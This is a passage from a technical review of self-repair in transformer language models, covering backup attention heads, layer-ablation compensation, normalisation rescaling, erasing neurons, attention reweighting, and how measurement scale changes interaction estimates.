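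The ablation effects of the three name movers are close to additive among themselves, but this doesn't show that the heads work independently, because the same backups respond to the loss of each. When a backup responds in proportion to the loss, the primaries it covers look additive. Suppose two primaries each write 2, and a silent backup restores 80 percent of whatever is missing. Removing one primary lowers the total by 0.4, and removing both lowers it by 0.8, so their interaction is zero, even though each primary has an interaction of +1.6 with the backup.

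The backups' response looks roughly proportional in Gong and colleagues' measurements. They scaled the name movers' output down in four equal steps. The size of the backups' output rose by 3.8, 7.7, 11.4 and 15.0 percent, while that of random heads rose by less than 1 percent. The average damage from ablating one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.104, also in nearly equal steps. The backups therefore respond gradually as the name movers weaken, rather than only once they are completely gone. This fits the additive trio, though it doesn't prove that proportional repair explains it.

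### How much of the repair do the eight backups carry?

Gong and colleagues also measured what each group of heads writes directly toward the right answer and away from the wrong one.

| Group | Intact model | Without the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

The name movers directly contribute 2.52, which is almost the whole logit difference, yet removing them lowers the logit difference by only 0.28. Gong and colleagues attribute the small drop to the eight documented backups, whose contribution triples. But the combined contribution of the other 133 heads changes by slightly more than that of the backups. These heads include the two negative name movers, which may have less signal to counteract once the name movers are gone. On these figures, the documented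 backups supply about half of the compensation that comes from attention heads.

In the freezing test, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held the eight backups at their intact-model outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This is smaller than both the 1.11 growth in the backups' direct contribution and the group interaction of 0.72. The three numbers were equal in the worked example but differ here, probably because freezing or removing the backups also changes later heads and the final normalisation.

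Freezing random sets of eight heads caused an average drop of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across the four prompt samples. The 0.57 drop from freezing the eight backups is within one standard deviation of that average, so this comparison is weaker evidence for their role than the joint ablation. Freezing eight heads selected by Gong and colleagues' own search method caused a drop of 0.90, and only four of those heads were on Wang and colleagues' list. Heads outside the list therefore seem to take part in the repair.

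### One backup at a time

Heads in the same group can differ widely in ways a group total doesn't show. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each backup head and the three name movers as a group. They replaced a head's output with its output on a paired sentence that had the same template but unrelated names. They averaged the results over 1,000 pairs. In the table, negative damage means the model does better without the head. The fourth column is the damage in the intact model plus the interaction.

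| Backup | Behaviour in the intact model | Damage, name movers present | Damage, name movers removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.10 |
| L10H2 | Copies both names | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
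| L11H9 | Copies both names | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
| L9H7 | Attends to the second "John", writes against it | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| L11H2 | Copies the first "John" | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |

The heads most similar to name movers mostly do not respond when the name movers are removed. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 have about the same effect with or without them. The two heads that interact most strongly with the name movers are L10H2, which copies both names, and L11H2, which copies the wrong one. L11H2 hurts performance on the task in the intact model but helps once the name movers are removed. So two heads can have similar roles without being able to replace each other. This limits what we can infer from Chen and colleagues' finding that OR gates mostly join heads with the same role.

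A head's layer explains part of this. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so the knockout can't change the input to L9H0 and L9H7 or what they write. Any interaction they have with the name movers must arise later in the model, for instance in the final normalisation. Wang and colleagues probably listed them as backups because of what they were already writing before the knockout. The layer-10 backups can respond to the loss of L9H6 and L9H9 but not L10H0, and only the layer-11 backups can respond to the loss of all three.

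The effects of removing each name mover alone are also odd. Removing L9H9 lowers the logit difference by 0.29 and removing L10H0 lowers it by 0.38, but removing L9H6 raises it by 0.47. This can happen if the rest of the model more than makes up for the loss. When researchers denoise one head at a time instead, L9H6 adds 1.09 and L9H9 adds 2.58.

L9H9's denoising effect exceeds its noising effect by 2.28, and this difference is the head's interaction with everything else that differs between the two sentences. Its eight pairwise interactions with the backups add up to only about 0.3. The two figures come from different starting points, so they don't have to match, but the gap suggests that much of what L9H9 interacts with is not on the list of backups.

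### Heads that depend on each other

The earlier stages of the circuit show the interactions expected of a chain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. All 36 interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, and every 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero.

The strongest of these interactions, −0.50, was between the induction head L5H5 and the S-inhibition head L8H6. Removing L5H5 alone causes a drop of 1.08. If its whole signal passed through L8H6, the interaction would be −1.08, so −0.50 suggests that about half of its effect depends on that head. Its interactions with all four S-inhibition heads add up to −1.01, close to its full effect. This sum ignores any higher-order interactions, but it fits the claim that L5H5 acts mainly through the S-inhibition heads.

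The S-inhibition heads have positive interactions with both negative name movers, up to +0.63. Neither type of head could perform the other's function. The negative name movers do about half as much harm after L8H6 is removed, so removing L8H6 and a negative name mover together reduces performance more than the separate results predict.

Ablating more heads can sometimes do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the logit difference by 4.75 when they ablated all 26 circuit heads, but by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads in the model. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs.

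The logit difference on these sentences starts at about 3.6, so a drop of 4.75 leaves the model favouring "John". When every head is ablated, none carries information about either name, and the logit difference is near zero. The heads outside the circuit must therefore push the model toward the wrong name once the circuit is ablated. Ablating these outside heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been ablated, which gives an interaction of −2.52 between the two groups.

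An AND gate would also give a negative sign, but the heads outside the circuit help in one setting and do harm in the other, so they are not simply a second component that the task needs. The sign also depends on how a researcher groups the heads, because the 26 circuit heads include the name movers and backups, whose interactions with each other are mostly positive.

### Do the two sets of results conflict?

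Gong and colleagues describe eight backup heads that produce the repair, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that several of the eight barely interact with the name movers. We need to compare what each group measured before concluding that these findings contradict each other.

| | Wang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Average over sentences with three unrelated names | Zeros | Output on one sentence with three unrelated names |
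| Main measure for backups | Direct effect after the knockout | Joint damage, direct contribution and freezing | Change in each head's damage |
| Backups considered | Individually | As a group of eight | Individually |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing a group of heads with its individual members. A group can have a strong effect even if several of its members do almost nothing. The eight interactions in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' table add up to 1.06, and L10H2 and L11H2 account for about four fifths of that. The sum leaves out interactions among the backups themselves, so it need not equal the group interaction of 0.72 from Gong and colleagues' figures, but it has the same sign and a similar size. Gong and colleagues give separate figures for only one head, L10H6, and the two sets of results agree fairly well on it. Its direct contribution rose by 0.14 after the knockout,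 from 0.07 to 0.21, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues give it an interaction of +0.10.

The replacement values may explain some of the remaining difference. Replacing a name mover's output with zeros removes the name it writes, while replacing it with an output from another sentence substitutes an irrelevant name. A later head that responds to whether any name has been copied would react only to the zeros, so its interaction would look smaller in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment. Some of the response in Gong and colleagues' experiment could also be off-distribution damage from the zeros.

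Some evidence suggests that the choice of replacement doesn't create the backups. Gong and colleagues ran their search with zeros, averages, resampled outputs and random noise, and the documented backups ranked high each time. However, they drew the resampled outputs from other IOI sentences, not from sentences with three unrelated names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied another task in GPT-2 small, comparing years. They measured interactions in six pairs of MLPs using averages and resampled outputs, but not zeros. Each pair's interaction kept its sign and had a similar size with both replacements.

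The main open question is whether L10H10 and L10H1 are backups or just two more name movers that are always active. Both can respond to the layer-9 name movers and both behave like name movers themselves, but neither becomes more important when the name movers' output is replaced with output from an unrelated sentence. They could still be backups that this replacement fails to trigger. Repeating the head-by-head measurement on the same prompts, with zeros as the replacement, would show which they are.

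## How common is self-repair, and what produces it?

The evidence for backup heads in GPT-2 small comes from one kind of sentence. McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model, and Rushing and Nanda looked for it in seven models on ordinary text. Both found that later components often compensate for part of what an ablation removes. The amount of repair varies widely, and some of it occurs without backup components.

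### Removing whole layers

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts that stop just before the answer, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured the logit of the model's top prediction minus the average logit over the vocabulary. They ablated one attention or MLP block at a time, so each attention ablation removed all the heads in a layer.

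For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because it also includes the disturbance to later blocks. The two measures correlated poorly, except in the late layers.

McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later block before and after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Many of the later MLP blocks changed as well. In the intact model these blocks lowered the logit that attention had raised, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

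McGrath and colleagues describe these examples as largely anecdotal, so they went on to measure every layer on every prompt. For each ablation they calculated

compensation = sum over later blocks of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before).

They then fitted a straight line that predicts the compensation from the direct effect of the ablated block. The slope estimates what fraction of the lost contribution the later blocks restore. It was below 1 for every attention layer past layer 13, and about 0.7 in the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest. The line fitted best at layer 23, where it explained 92 percent of the variation in compensation between prompts. This figure measures how closely the compensation followed the loss, not how much of the loss was restored.

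The type of block that responds most depends on the depth of the ablation. After early ablations, changes in later attention layers contributed more than changes in MLP blocks. By layer 22, the MLP response was more predictive. At layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLP blocks erasing less, and hardly any came from other attention heads growing in importance.

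Dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as a cause of backup behaviour, can't explain these results, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it. Dropout could still strengthen self-repair in models that use it.

McGrath and colleagues never ablated two layers together, so they did not measure an interaction. If nothing else responded, the interaction between layers 18 and 20 would equal the increase in what layer 20 writes, as with a backup head. But layer 20 may restore the logit without replacing everything that layer 18 supplied. They could not tell whether it also replaces the features that other layers would have read from layer 18, and they note that finding out would take multiple ablations.

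### Removing single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads on The Pile, a large collection of training text. Their seven models were GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama-7B, and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token. They define

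self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in that logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. The replacement has little to do with the correct token, so the head's new direct effect is close to zero and ΔDE is roughly minus the old one. Self-repair is then the head's direct effect minus the damage from ablating it. The table shows possible outcomes for a head with a direct effect of 0.5.

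| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Later components also do worse (breakage) |
| −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overshoot: the logit is higher without the head |

Most heads contribute noticeably to only a small share of tokens, so an average over all text would mainly cover cases where the head wrote almost nothing and there was nothing to repair. Rushing and Nanda therefore measured each head on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was highest. On these tokens, many heads in later layers showed positive self-repair, while ablations in early layers tended to cause breakage. Selecting tokens this way makes the measurement more likely to reflect the head's actual role, but the result describes how models respond to losing a strong contribution, not how they respond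 on a typical token.

The repair was usually partial, so ablating one of these heads still lowered the logit by a small but noticeable amount. It also varied widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed self-repair on average, but with wide scatter. The other two showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. One of these two often had a large direct effect, which suggests that later components may repair its loss almost completely. On some tokens the repair exceeded the direct effect, and the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda picked these heads by hand, so the plots don't show how often each pattern occurs.

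This variation rules out a fixed rate of repair. Heimersheim and Nanda's description of a backup that restores 70 percent of the loss reasonably summarizes the middle layers in one model, but Rushing and Nanda's measurements show that not all late heads recover 70 percent of their direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have any self-repair. But these heads often work by supplying information to later heads, as in the name-mover circuit, and a measure based on direct effects can't detect whether another component replaces that information. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their results cover only the repair of direct effects.

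### Does repair weaken as models grow?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All six were trained on the same data in the same order, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing unrelated models would. The task was again to complete sentences about Mary and John. Gupta and colleagues ablated the heads that attend to the correct name and raise its logit, starting with the strongest.

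Because the ten strongest heads contribute different amounts in different models, Gupta and colleagues compared models by estimating what happens in each when the ablated heads' combined direct contribution falls by 0.5. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network added back about 0.55, so the logit difference ended slightly above its original value. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the logit difference fell by about 0.38, so the rest of the network repaired only about a quarter of the loss.

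Two kinds of response were weaker in larger models. Some late heads lower the logit of the name the model favours, and they lower it less after the ablation. This offset about 73 percent of the loss in the smallest model, but only a little over 10 percent in the largest. The other attention heads also compensated less. In a test with new prompts and a loss of about 0.8, their net response offset about 80 percent of the remaining loss in the smallest model and 9 percent in the largest. This response dropped abruptly with model size, from about as large as the remaining loss in the three smallest models to about a tenth of it in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more.

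These results limit how far the earlier ones generalise, but they don't show that large models lack self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found about 70 percent repair in a 7-billion-parameter model. They removed whole layers, used factual prompts and measured a single logit, whereas Gupta and colleagues removed selected heads and measured the difference between the logits of two names. A change that raises both logits equally counts as repair on the first measure but cancels out on the second.

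Gupta and colleagues also found repair after milder damage. They rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, with deliberately poor settings, which left the heads active but less accurate. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, while the logit difference fell by only 0.54. So the rest of the model can offset damage to components that are still active. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) distinguishes repair after internal ablation from recovery from misspelled or missing words in a prompt.

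### Rescaling by the final normalisation

The simplest mechanism is the final normalisation, which doesn't require any other component to respond to a head's removal. A head's output usually points partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it lowers σ, the scale the normalisation divides by, and enlarges the other components' contributions towards the correct answer.

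Pythia models allow a clean test of whether the final normalisation contributes to self-repair. Their attention and MLP blocks run in parallel within each layer, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for heads in that layer. They also ablated heads while freezing all later components at their original outputs, so that only the normalisation could change. The change in normalisation alone restored a significant part of the logit.

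A small example shows how this produces an interaction. Suppose heads A and B each write 3 in the answer direction, and the rest of the model writes 8 at right angles to it. The score is the amount in the answer direction divided by the length of the whole stream.

- With both heads, the length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so the score is 6/10 = 0.6.
- With one head, the length is √(3² + 8²) ≈ 8.54, so the score is 3/8.54 ≈ 0.351.
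- With neither head, the score is 0.

Removing either head alone causes damage of 0.249, and removing both causes damage of 0.6. The interaction is 0.6 − 0.249 − 0.249 ≈ +0.10. Neither head's output depends on whether the other is present. Each head has a direct effect of 0.3, so when one head is removed, the normalisation repairs 0.051 of that effect, or 17 percent.

The size of this interaction depends on how much of the stream's length the two heads supply.

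| Written by the rest of the model | Score with both heads | Score with one head | Interaction | Interaction as a share of the intact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.986 | 0.949 | +0.911 | 92% |
| 8 | 0.600 | 0.351 | +0.102 | 17% |
| 80 | 0.0748 | 0.0375 | +0.0002 | 0.2% |

The two heads behave almost exactly like an OR pair when they make up most of the stream, but their effects are nearly additive when they make up little of it.

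Normalisation can also make an interaction negative. Let C be the component that writes the 8. Removing C raises the score from 0.6 to 1, because only the answer direction is left, so D({C}) = −0.4. Removing A as well leaves the score at 1, so D({A, C}) is also −0.4. The interaction between A and C is therefore −0.4 − 0.249 + 0.4 = −0.249, although C writes nothing for or against the answer.

Ablations tend to shrink σ in practice. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was highest, σ fell on 91 percent of tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda chose this head because it shows the effect well. Zero ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been increasing it. For one head in GPT-2 small, though, zero ablation changed σ about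 as much as the other two methods did.

### How much of the repair is rescaling?

Rushing and Nanda split self-repair into changes in the direct effects of later heads, changes in the direct effects of later MLPs, and a remainder that they assign to the final normalisation. They divide this remainder by the ablated head's original direct effect to get their estimate of "around 30%". The figure is therefore a share of the direct effect, although elsewhere they describe it as a share of the self-repair. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and total self-repair of 0.3, normalisation would account for 0.15, or half of the repair.

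The raw ratios were often too extreme to average, so Rushing and Nanda clipped them to between 0 and 100 percent. Clipping can make the average positive when the true average is zero. For example, if rescaling adds 50 percent of the direct effect on one token and removes 50 percent on another, clipping raises the average from zero to 25 percent. They add that because rescaling often exceeds the entire direct effect, the figure might partly reflect how often that happens. They treat it as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise measurement.

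Three later papers checked whether rescaling could explain the repair they had measured. Gong and colleagues looked for the backups in GPT-2 small by ranking heads on how much their ablation effects grew once the name movers were removed. When they held the normalisation fixed, the documented backups stood out more clearly, whereas the growth would have disappeared if rescaling had produced it. This makes sense if rescaling amplifies many of the remaining heads, making the backups harder to tell apart from the rest.

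Gupta and colleagues directly calculated how much of the repair came from normalisation in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. After they ablated ten of the heads that retrieve the right name, the rest of the model repaired 0.97 of the logit difference. Reduced suppression supplied 0.32, and the net change in all the other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51. Normalisation supplied the remaining 0.14 or so, about one seventh of the repair. The normalisation term never exceeded 0.21, however many heads they ablated. Beyond about 140 heads, it became slightly negative and added to the damage.

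Ahmad and colleagues studied four instruction-tuned models that judged statements as true or false. They changed the signal of one or two important neurons and measured how later units' contributions to the verdict changed. Normalisation explained an even smaller share here, at most 4.5 percent of the change they audited.

The gap between 30 percent and 4.5 percent comes in large part from what each team measured. Normalisation multiplies the measured quantity, so it has a larger absolute effect on larger quantities. The 2 percent rescaling that adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 would add only 0.09 to the logit difference of about 4.6 in the GPT-2 XL experiment. Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of a single later unit, which a 2 percent rescaling changes by 2 percent. They also changed only one or two neurons, which probably shifts σ much less than removing a head does.

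These results are compatible because rescaling can hide much of a head's effect on a single logit but is a minor part of the repair on measures that compare two answers. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Ahmad and colleagues repeated the original measurement on ordinary text, so their lower shares do not replace the 30 percent figure for ordinary text.

### Neurons that stop erasing

The second mechanism is the reduced erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in late MLP blocks, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. In their example, an early component P adds x to a logit, and a later component N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7x, so together they contribute 0.3x. When P is ablated, N subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The other 0.7x of P's direct effect counts as self-repair.

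In this example, removing P does 0.3x of damage, removing N does −0.7x because the logit rises, and removing both does 0.3x, so the interaction I is +0.7x. A head with a backup that restores 0.7 of its effect would give the same interaction, although N never supports the answer.

This happens only if N depends on P. Suppose an earlier component drives both, and N subtracts 0.7x whether or not P is present. Removing P then causes the full damage of x, and the interaction is 0.3x − x + 0.7x = 0, so two components can write in opposite directions without interacting.

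Rushing and Nanda looked for this behaviour in single neurons. They ablated a head just before the final MLP block of Pythia-160M and selected the tokens on which that block repaired the most. For each token, they found the neuron that contributed most to the repair. Most of these neurons had lowered the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The block as a whole usually raised the correct logit, so measuring only the whole block would have hidden this erasure.

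A few neurons can account for much of the repair on a given token. In Llama-7B, whose MLP blocks have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that contributed most to the repair made up for at least 10 percent of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Rushing and Nanda found similar concentration in three smaller models, testing one head in each.

A handful of neurons doesn't explain the whole response. Picking the largest of thousands of changes on every token will turn up some large values even if most of the changes are noise. The biggest repairing neurons can also add up to more than the block's total repair, because other neurons change in the opposite direction. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60 percent of the neurons in the final block hardly change, while the other 40 percent make small changes that mostly cancel but aren't negligible in total. In Llama-7B, of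 the neurons that repaired the most, only the top one had typically been erasing in the intact model.

The neurons involved also differ between prompts. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where the Pythia-160M head received the most repair and identified the ten most active repairing neurons on each. No neuron was in the top ten on more than 16 percent of these tokens. So a researcher who identifies the erasing neurons on one prompt and ablates them on another may find little interaction with the head.

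They chose not to give an overall share for anti-erasure, because small changes to the experiment could have changed it a lot. The nearest figure is McGrath and colleagues' result for layer 23, where the MLP blocks supplied almost all of the response. That result concerns a whole attention layer in a different model and doesn't separate individual neurons.

### Attention that moves to another position

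A third mechanism works inside a single attention head. The head computes a score for each position it can attend to, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head copies information from the positions in proportion to their weights. Lowering one score therefore raises the weights of all the other positions.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe attention self-repair, in which the softmax moves weight from a removed position to the remaining ones and can thereby preserve the head's output. In their example, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the first score moves its weight to the second position, which holds the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing only the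 second score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third position and lowers the output to 0, so the interaction is +1, as in an OR gate.

The repair is incomplete when some weight goes to a position with different information. With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the output is 0.9. Removing one of the two large scores raises the other's weight to 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82, so the damage is about 0.08. Removing both causes damage of 0.9, so the interaction is about +0.74.

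The interaction depends on whether the researcher intervenes before or after the softmax. If the researcher deletes a weight after the softmax, the other weights stay as they are. In the first example, deleting either weight then lowers the output by 0.5, deleting both lowers it by 1, and the interaction is zero. The positions hold the same information in both experiments, but the head can replace one position with the other only when a score is removed before the softmax.

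Edin and colleagues show why gradients miss this. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change in one score while the others stay fixed. If a is a score, s a weight and g the effect of a unit of weight on the final logit z, then

∂z/∂a(j) = s(j) × Σ s(k) × (g(j) − g(k)),

where the sum runs over the other positions k. If position k supplies the same information as position j, then g(j) = g(k) and the term for k is zero. In the first example, the gradient for the first score is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0 + 0 × 1) = 0, although half of the output comes from that position. A method that ranks connections by their gradients would treat this score as irrelevant.

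This can also affect the ablation of whole components. Suppose a name appears twice in a text and an earlier head directs a later head's attention to the first occurrence. Without the earlier head, the later head may attend more to the second occurrence and copy the same name. Another head that directs the later head's attention to the second occurrence would then interact positively with the earlier head, because both affect the later head's softmax.

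Edin and colleagues looked for attention self-repair in seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using six datasets. They took the most important 1 percent of attention weights and kept the cases in which at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly the same effect on the output per unit of weight. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. When they removed the two largest scores in these cases, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects.

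This supports the mechanism but is weaker evidence of how much the mechanism matters. Edin and colleagues selected cases in which the positions already supplied nearly the same thing, so the formula predicts positive interactions there. The counts also depend on thresholds they chose to get a countable set of examples. The counts do not measure how much of the self-repair after ablating a head comes from attention moving to other positions.

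## How much does the interaction depend on how it is measured?

An interaction combines four scores, so it depends on how a researcher measures them. The choice of output scale, replacement for the removed components, pair of prompts to compare and set of prompts to average over can change the size of I, and sometimes its sign.

### Logits, probabilities and accuracy

Suppose heads A and B each add 3 to the logit difference, and the rest of the model adds nothing. The logit difference is 6 with both heads, 3 with one and 0 with neither, so I = 6 − 3 − 3 = 0. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts these logit differences into probabilities of 0.998, 0.953 and 0.5. Removing one head lowers the probability by 0.045 and removing both lowers it by 0.498, so the interaction is about +0.41. The heads look like an OR pair on this scale, although their behavior hasn't changed.

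The sigmoid is nearly flat at high probabilities and steep in the middle, so the first removal lowers the probability slightly and the second lowers it much more. At low probabilities the curve bends the other way, so the sign of I depends on the output of the rest of the model.

| Rest of the model writes | Probability with both heads | With one head | With neither | I in logits | I in probability |
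|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0 | +0.41 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |
| −6 | 0.500 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0 | −0.41 |

Accuracy is more extreme because it depends only on whether the logit difference is above zero. If the rest of the model contributes −1 to the logit difference, the answer is wrong only when both heads are missing, and I = +1. If it contributes −4, the answer is right only when both are present, and I = −1. Two heads whose effects on the logit difference are additive can therefore look like a perfect OR or AND gate.

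Trained models often operate on the flat part of the curve that relates logits to probability. On the Mary-and-John task, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 for GPT-2 small, which makes the right name 33 times as probable as the wrong one. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that raising a probability from 99 to 99.9999 percent takes 9.22 logits. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

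Taking the logarithm of the probability doesn't solve the problem. In the first row of the table, the log-probabilities are −0.002, −0.049 and −0.693, which gives I ≈ +0.60. The usual training loss is the negative log-probability. With only two possible answers, this loss gives a positive interaction for any two components that help additively in logits. *Accordion* measured damage as a rise in loss and found negative interactions between neighbouring layers, so the curve relating logits to loss probably doesn't explain them, although this argument is weaker with a whole vocabulary of possible answers.

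Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared probability and logit difference on the same experiments. They denoised one head at a time on the name task, starting from a corrupted prompt on which the model gave the original answer a probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower that probability by at most 0.03. The effect of the negative name mover L11H10 was −0.022, too close to the average head's effect for their test to detect. They found both negative name movers when they used logit difference. The limit on how far probability can fall also limits how large an interaction with a harmful head can be.

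Zhang and Nanda also restored several adjacent MLP blocks at once in GPT-2 XL and compared the result with the sum of the single restorations. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 blocks, the peak joint gain in probability was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the sums. This excess corresponds to a negative I, as for an AND pair. Part of the excess may come from the probability scale, because a corrupted run starts at a low probability, where additive gains in logits produce more than additive gains in probability. However, the joint gain was typically at least 20 percent larger than the sum across their combinations of metrics and corruption methods, so the scale probably doesn't explain all of the excess.

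The logit difference is the most natural default for a transformer, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and the logit difference is almost a linear function of that stream. However, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that logits measure additive contributions only if one ignores the final normalisation, and it reports both logits and probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that indiscriminately damaging a model that already favours the wrong answer makes it less confident in that answer, which raises the logit difference. If a first ablation leaves the model confidently wrong, a second can therefore appear to help just by making it less confident.

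### Which interactions can a change of scale remove?

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem, because they usually want to draw conclusions about something hidden, such as the amount of information in memory, from a measure such as the proportion of words recalled. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) reviews Geoff Loftus's 1978 argument that some interactions disappear under a suitable monotonic change of scale (one that keeps all scores in the same order), while others survive every such change.

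To see which is which, let g be an increasing function that converts the old scores into new ones. The pair is additive on the new scale if

g(v(11)) − g(v(01)) = g(v(10)) − g(v(00)).

The left side is the effect of A when B is present, and the right side is its effect when B is absent. An increasing function cannot change the sign of either side, so if A helps in one case and hurts in the other, no g makes the two sides equal. The same holds for the effect of B. If each component's effect is nonzero and has the same sign in both cases, some increasing g makes the pair additive.

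The interaction in most OR-like and AND-like pairs is therefore removable. In the earlier example of a primary head and a partial backup, the score was 4.5 with both heads, 3.5 without the primary, 4 without the backup and 1 without either, and the interaction was +2. If a new scale changes 4.5 to 6.5 and leaves the other three scores the same, removing the primary lowers the score by 3, removing the backup lowers it by 2.5 and removing both lowers it by 5.5, so I = 0.

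An ideal OR gate is a borderline case. Removing A while B is present has no effect on performance, and an increasing function cannot turn that zero into a loss. But if the single removals lower performance even slightly, some change of scale removes the interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues extend Loftus's classification to interactions "on the cusp" between removable and nonremovable.

Interactions that reverse the sign of an effect depend less on the choice of scale. The backup head L11H2 lowers GPT-2 small's average logit difference when the name movers are present and raises it when they are removed, so no monotonic rescaling of these averages can make the effects of L11H2 and the name movers additive. Rescaling each prompt's score before averaging could still change the result, because it may give some prompts more weight than others.

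In genetics, some interactions lose statistical significance when the measurement scale changes, while others remain. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 statistically significant interactions between genetic scores and sex. Taking logarithms made 23.4 percent of them non-significant, and allowing other powers of the measured trait raised this to 46.3 percent. A very strong interaction for height disappeared on the log scale, whereas interactions for testosterone mostly remained. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* (Sailer and Harms, 2017) estimated and corrected for the scale in seven datasets on combinations of mutations. Five had a nonlinear scale, but significant interactions among three or more mutations remained in all seven after the correction.

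Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, warn that researchers who accept only reversals will overlook important interactions. They also warn against choosing a scale that removes an interaction but has no clear meaning. The scale that made the primary and its backup additive has this fault, since it treats the step from 4 to 4.5 as equal to the step from 1 to 3.5. For ordinary backups, a claim about the sign of I needs a reason for preferring one scale. The additive structure of the residual stream is a reason to prefer logits.

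### One component and everything that bypasses it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that single-component experiments contain an interaction too. They take a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt and one component M. The bypass of M is everything that carries information past M, including the stream that enters the layer and the other heads in that layer. Y(b,m) is the score, where b is 1 if the bypass has its clean value and 0 if it has its corrupted value, and m is defined the same way for M's output.

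The loss from noising M is the natural indirect effect,

NIE = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0).

The gain from denoising M is the pure indirect effect,

PIE = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0).

Subtracting the second from the first gives

INT = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0),

and therefore NIE = PIE + INT. This is an exact identity that needs no assumptions about the network. PIE is the effect of M when the bypass carries corrupted signals, and INT is the amount by which that effect changes when the bypass carries clean ones.

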